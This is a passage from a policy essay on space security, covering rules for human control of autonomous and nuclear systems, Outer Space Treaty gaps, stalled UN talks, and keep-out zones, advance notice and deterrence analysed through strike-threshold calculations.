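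Congress may go further. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require operators to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, with a fail-safe that returns them to manual control. It would also create a record of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the missing data on error rates. The bill's passage was uncertain when Liang wrote in the summer.

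GAO found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to apply the existing rules, had filled 3 of its 10 posts as of February 2026 and that 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command with a component in each service (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

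Military space doctrine gives commanders little guidance on automated decisions. The Space Force's basic doctrine of April 2025 defines orbital and electromagnetic warfare, but according to The Space Review, it doesn't settle who has authority over a spacecraft that acts on its own or who answers for its mistakes. General targeting doctrine may be starting to address such systems. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, writes that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved changes covering "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", but a company blog is weak evidence for so large a change. Koskina (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Space Law*, notes that the space treaties keep every object under the legal authority of the state that launched it but contain no rules for AI.

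On November 16, 2024, U.S. President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding, neither side can check the other's compliance, and Russia was not part of it.

The Lima statement is also narrower than Washington's earlier commitments. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to *informing* as well as executing a decision to use nuclear weapons, which would include the judgment that an attack is under way. A White House framework repeated that standard in October 2024, but NSPM-11 has since rescinded the memorandum it accompanied, along with that memorandum's "associated guidance", and NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons. A policy statement in the 2025 defense act still calls for positive human action in carrying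 out a president's nuclear orders, and the Senate bill would bar AI from the decision to launch. Under the act, the bill or the Lima statement, a president could keep sole control of the launch order while relying on software to judge whether an enemy is attacking the warning satellites.

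## Agreements and postures that would reduce the pressure to strike first

Anyone with good radars and telescopes can see who breaks rules about where spacecraft fly. Rules on human control are harder to check because they apply inside command centers and computers, where rivals can't look.

An easily checked measure is of little use if it barely affects the strike threshold, the probability of being attacked above which striking first looks better than waiting. A measure can raise the threshold by reducing the benefit of striking first (a lower S1) or the harm from being struck (a higher S2). It can also lower p, a government's estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack.

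| Measure | Main effect | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | Keeps S2 high for owners of large constellations | Not from a distance |
| Pledge against destructive missile tests | Little effect on S1 or S2 | Yes, from the launch and the debris |
| Keep-out zones | Lower S1 and raise S2 | Yes, by tracking |
| Notice of close approaches | Lowers p | Partly, by comparing the flight with the notice |
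| Spreading satellites | Raises S2 | Yes, by counting |
| Separate nuclear and conventional satellites | Gives an enemy less reason to attack warning satellites | Hardly |
| Spares and rapid launch | Raise S2 | Partly |
| Weapons in orbit to deter | Lower the enemy's S1 if they would survive its strike, and can raise it if they wouldn't | No |

### The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The ban protects the resilience of large constellations, because a nuclear weapon is the only weapon that could quickly disable thousands of satellites.

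The Outer Space Treaty bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but not building one for that purpose, so Russia could finish a nuclear-armed satellite and keep it on the ground without breaking the treaty. A member can withdraw on a year's notice. Members may visit one another's bases on the Moon, but they have no right to inspect satellites. To check a suspicious satellite for a warhead, a country would probably have to fly a radiation detector close to it, and such approaches alarm satellite owners.

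In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and to urge states not to develop weapons for that purpose. The treaty does not ban their development, and the resolution would have narrowed that gap. Thirteen of the 15 members voted in favor, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia objected that the text left out other weapons. It had backed an amendment calling for a ban on all weapons in space, which failed with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention.

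In 2008 and again in 2014, Russia and China proposed a treaty that would ban placing any weapon in orbit and using force against satellites. If everyone obeyed it, it would remove the orbital weapons that their owners must use or lose, which would considerably raise the threshold for striking first. But the draft would let countries keep their ground-based missiles, and it has no system for checking compliance. Governments can't agree on what a space weapon is, or on whether they need a definition, according to an article by Katariina Simonen in the Journal of Autonomy and Security Studies (2026). Townsend illustrates the difficulty with a satellite that Chinese researchers proposed in 2018, which would push debris out of orbit with a laser but could also serve as a test bed for a weapon.

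### Pledges against destructive tests

In April 2022, five months after Russia destroyed one of its own satellites, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. About three dozen countries have since made the same promise, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to urge every state to do so. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. These are three of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles since 2007, and none of them has made the pledge.

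Outsiders can easily check a pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests, because they can detect both the launch and the debris. But the pledge does little to reduce the pressure to strike first, because a country that has already tested its missile can keep it, practice by aiming to miss, and use it in a war. The pledge also covers only missiles launched from Earth, so it would not have covered the weapon that China fired from a satellite in October 2026. *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) cites two people who told Reuters that the test left no dangerous debris field.

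### Where the UN talks stand

Diplomats now discuss these questions in a UN working group on preventing an arms race in outer space. It is scheduled to hold two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, according to nuclear-news' *United Nations Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* (2026). The group replaced two earlier ones, one meant to work on norms of behavior, which Western governments prefer, and the other on a legal ban on weapons, which Russia and China prefer. Both camps now meet in the same group, but the merger did not settle their disagreement.

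The first session, in April 2025, stalled over that argument, according to Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025). West saw cautious progress that July but also silence about key threats. The second year of talks has ended with arguably very little achieved, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), and West says the opposing governments seem to live in two different worlds.

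A compromise between voluntary norms and binding treaties is at least conceivable. The EU wants norms of responsible behavior alongside future binding agreements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* (2026). VCDNP's *A Results Oriented and Form Flexible Approach to PAROS* (2026), from a disarmament research center in Vienna, proposes implementing practical measures first and later writing the ones that work into a treaty. It finds that governments have already identified the main threats and possible solutions but have written few if any of those solutions into national regulations. They could do so without the UN's permission, so the stalemate in Geneva doesn't fully explain the delay.

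### Notice of close approaches

Advance notice is one practical way to reduce the pressure to strike first. In its July 2026 *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group*, the Secure World Foundation urged states to announce launches, maneuvers and close approaches where possible, to avoid approaches the other side hasn't agreed to, and to register military satellites promptly. States could send the information through the UN, which already distributes such reports under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty.

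Advance notice of a close approach can reassure a satellite's owner, but its effect depends on whether an attacker would lie. In an earlier example, a government put the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 percent, and an unexplained approach to its warning satellite raised this to 9 percent. Suppose that states start announcing nine out of ten harmless approaches. If attackers never announce theirs, an announced approach is harmless, but an unannounced one now raises the estimate to 50 percent, so forgetting to give notice becomes much more dangerous. If attackers always announce theirs, an announced approach raises the estimate to 10 percent, so the notice doesn't reassure the owner. A notice that gives the planned path and the closest distance is harder to abuse, because trackers can see when the craft departs from the plan.

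Governments also have a reason to dislike giving advance notice of inspections. The United States photographs other countries' satellites in GEO, and an owner that knew when the photographs would be taken could hide whatever it didn't want seen.

### How wide a keep-out zone would have to be

A keep-out zone is a region around a satellite that other countries agree not to enter. Townsend points out that American doctrine allowed active defense against "imminent" threats to satellites without defining the term, so a rival couldn't know whether sharing an orbit counted as one or whether its craft had to come within some distance. A zone would settle this by giving crews and software the same clear boundary. A country can't declare a zone unilaterally, because the Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming any part of space as their own.

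The zone has to be wide enough for the owner to respond after a craft crosses its edge. The radius is the closing speed multiplied by the response time. A crew as slow as Jackal's needs about 40 minutes, 30 to plan and 10 for weak thrusters to move the satellite 1.8 km off its path. If officers have approved the responses beforehand, the total might be 15 minutes.

| Closing speed | Radius if planning takes 30 minutes | Radius if planning takes 5 minutes |
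|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 24 km | 9 km |
| 27 m/s, the speed at which Cosmos 2523 left its parent craft | 65 km | 24 km |
| 100 m/s | 240 km | 90 km |

Preparing responses in advance therefore shrinks the zone by more than half, though these figures ignore the orbital terms. Moving 1.8 km would avoid a projectile that can't steer, but perhaps not a weapon that can. A zone of this size would not stop a jammer or a missile fired from Earth.

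Zones are practical in GEO only for a few satellites. The GEO ring is about 265,000 km around and holds roughly 600 working satellites, or one every 440 km on average. A zone with a radius of 240 km takes up 480 km of the ring, so there isn't room for every satellite to have one. Several satellites often share a slot about 150 km wide, so a protected satellite's neighbors would have to move or get an exemption. But ten such zones, enough for most of the world's missile-warning satellites in GEO, would occupy less than 2 percent of the ring. A satellite moving past one could detour 250 km above the ring and return using about 18 m/s of delta-v, roughly what it uses in four months to hold its position.

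In low orbit, a zone based on distance alone would fail immediately. Around 550 km up, there are about two satellites per 10 million cubic kilometers. A zone with a 50 km radius has a cross-section of about 7,900 square kilometers, and other satellites typically cross it at 10 km/s. The earlier collision formula gives 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 7,900 × 10, or 0.016 intrusions per second, which is about one a minute, and nearly all of them would be harmless.

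A better rule for low orbit would cover satellites that stay and ignore those that fly straight through. States could agree not to match another country's satellite in both orbital plane and altitude without its consent. That rule would have put Russia's satellites near ICEYE-X36 under suspicion by May 2026, five months before Cosmos 2612 made its closest approach. It would cause false alarms, because many imaging satellites use similar planes to photograph places at the same time of day. It would also miss a craft that rammed its target where their orbits cross.

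### Watching behavior instead of inspecting software

An agreement could instead limit autonomy directly, for example by banning spacecraft that ram or jam without a person's approval. Nobody has found a good way to verify compliance with such a ban. Governments keep this software secret, and even if one let inspectors read it, they couldn't confirm that the same program was running on the satellite. The operator could also replace the software by radio the day after an inspection. Countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons in general recently agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding rules, according to NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

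Designers might program a spacecraft to retreat from a satellite whenever it loses contact with its operators. A country could demonstrate this by cutting its links to the spacecraft while other countries watch. Observers would learn that the spacecraft can retreat, but they couldn't rule out that a hidden laser link or a maneuver stored in advance was responsible. They would also have no guarantee that the software would do the same in a war.

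A distance rule avoids most of this difficulty. A spacecraft 65 km away gives its neighbor the same warning time whether a person or a program is steering it, and a malfunctioning program has to cross the same distance. But obeying the rule in peacetime reveals little about what a spacecraft will do once fighting starts, so the rule gives a satellite's owner time to respond without revealing the other side's plans.

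### What a country can do by itself

Townsend advises hedging by building strong defenses and spreading military functions over many satellites. He thinks at least one space power probably wants more than security, and if so, restraint would leave a country that depends on satellites dangerously exposed. But if its rivals only want security, an arms race would create the danger it was meant to prevent. When attack and defense are about evenly matched and others can tell them apart, a country can choose defensive forces without falling behind, which shows that it doesn't plan to attack.

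Spreading satellites is the safest part of this advice, since rivals can count the satellites and most of them threaten nothing in orbit. The United States is doing this quickly. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in December that it was launching more than 200 satellites in the last three months of 2026, according to *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026). The main objection is that a constellation that survives attack keeps guiding its owner's missiles, which gives a rival a motive to build a nuclear weapon for use in orbit.

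Separating nuclear from conventional missions would remove an enemy's reason to attack missile-warning satellites in a conventional war. Townsend considers these satellites' link to nuclear deterrence their best protection and calls it dangerous to give them battlefield missions too. But if a purely nuclear satellite went silent, its owner would have more reason to fear a nuclear strike, because an enemy would have had no conventional reason to attack it. Rivals also have no way to confirm that the separation is real.

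Spare satellites and rapid launch shorten the time a country goes without a service. In the earlier example, being struck first cost a country 80 points and the strike threshold was 50 percent. Suppose those 80 points represent two weeks without satellites. If replacements restored half the service after three days, the loss would fall to about 49 points and the threshold would rise to 82 percent. GPS already keeps spares in orbit, with 32 active satellites when 24 would be enough.

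That calculation assumes that the enemy doesn't shoot down the replacements or bomb the launch pads. RAND warned in September 2026 that the United States may lack the engineers to rebuild its space systems in a future war. Spares already in orbit don't depend on wartime launches, but an attacker can find and track them beforehand.

### Weapons in orbit as a deterrent

The United States argues that its orbital weapons make an attack less likely. Dinner quotes the Space Force as saying "our aim is deterrence". According to Altman, Meink said the United States and its allies had long held back from developing space weapons in the hope that others would too. China kept testing, and in Meink's view it eventually became "irresponsible" not to prepare a defense. American restraint was never complete, since the United States ran an orbital intercept experiment in 1986 and shot down a satellite in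 2008.

The argument works if the weapons could survive a first strike and hit back. If the threat of retaliation cut an enemy's result from striking first from 60 to 40, its threshold for striking first would rise from 50 to 75 percent. But weapons in orbit are easy to track. If the enemy could destroy them in a first strike, its result from striking first might rise to 70. If fear of those weapons also lowered its result from being struck to 10, its threshold would drop to 33 percent. Mobile jammers on the ground could pose much the same threat and would be harder to find.

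Secrecy also weakens the threat, because an enemy that doesn't know what the American weapons do can't easily estimate how much it would lose by attacking, and it may guess too low.

In September, experts quoted in *US military has 'on-orbit' space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals* (Novelly, 2026) said the announcement might lead China and Russia to act more openly. China's test followed within weeks, but the timing is poor evidence that the announcement caused it. A photograph in Altman's article shows Shiyan-33, the satellite that fired the weapon, already in orbit on August 23, three weeks before Meink spoke. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said that China tried to disguise the test with a missile launch from the ground. A government that wanted to respond publicly to the United States would be unlikely to have done that.

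### If a rival cheats

A country that cheats can gain from its rival's restraint. In the earlier example, the strike threshold fell to 28 percent when both countries stationed swarms beside each other's satellites. A keep-out zone that both respected would raise it back to 50 percent. If only one country broke the rule, its result from striking first would rise from 60 to 75 and its threshold would fall to 31 percent. The honest country's result if attacked would drop from 20 to 10, lowering its threshold to 44 percent. The cheater would therefore be more tempted to attack than the honest country, which would have good reason to expect an attack.

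A state that breaks an agreement gains more the longer it can hide the violation. Trackers would probably notice within days if a swarm gathered inside an agreed zone, and the victim could then move its satellites, protest or send craft of its own. But a nuclear warhead inside a satellite could stay hidden until it exploded.

Hedging against cheaters can also undermine cooperation. Gallagher and Sankaran find that during the Cold War, cooperation in space became less stable the more the United States hedged or advertised its readiness to outcompete the Soviet Union. The less explicitly the two governments communicated, the harder it was to know whether the other side had understood a signal of restraint. An American review concluded in 2014 that the effort to encourage mutual restraint had failed. Yet no country has deliberately destroyed another's satellite, a norm that Gallagher and Sankaran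 trace to the same Cold War efforts.

This objection applies much more to guard satellites and orbital weapons than to spare satellites, because a rival has little to fear from a spare. It also doesn't rule out hedges outside space. A country that doubts the nuclear ban will hold can keep cables, aircraft and ground radars that do part of its satellites' work, and an explosion in low orbit would leave most of those undamaged.
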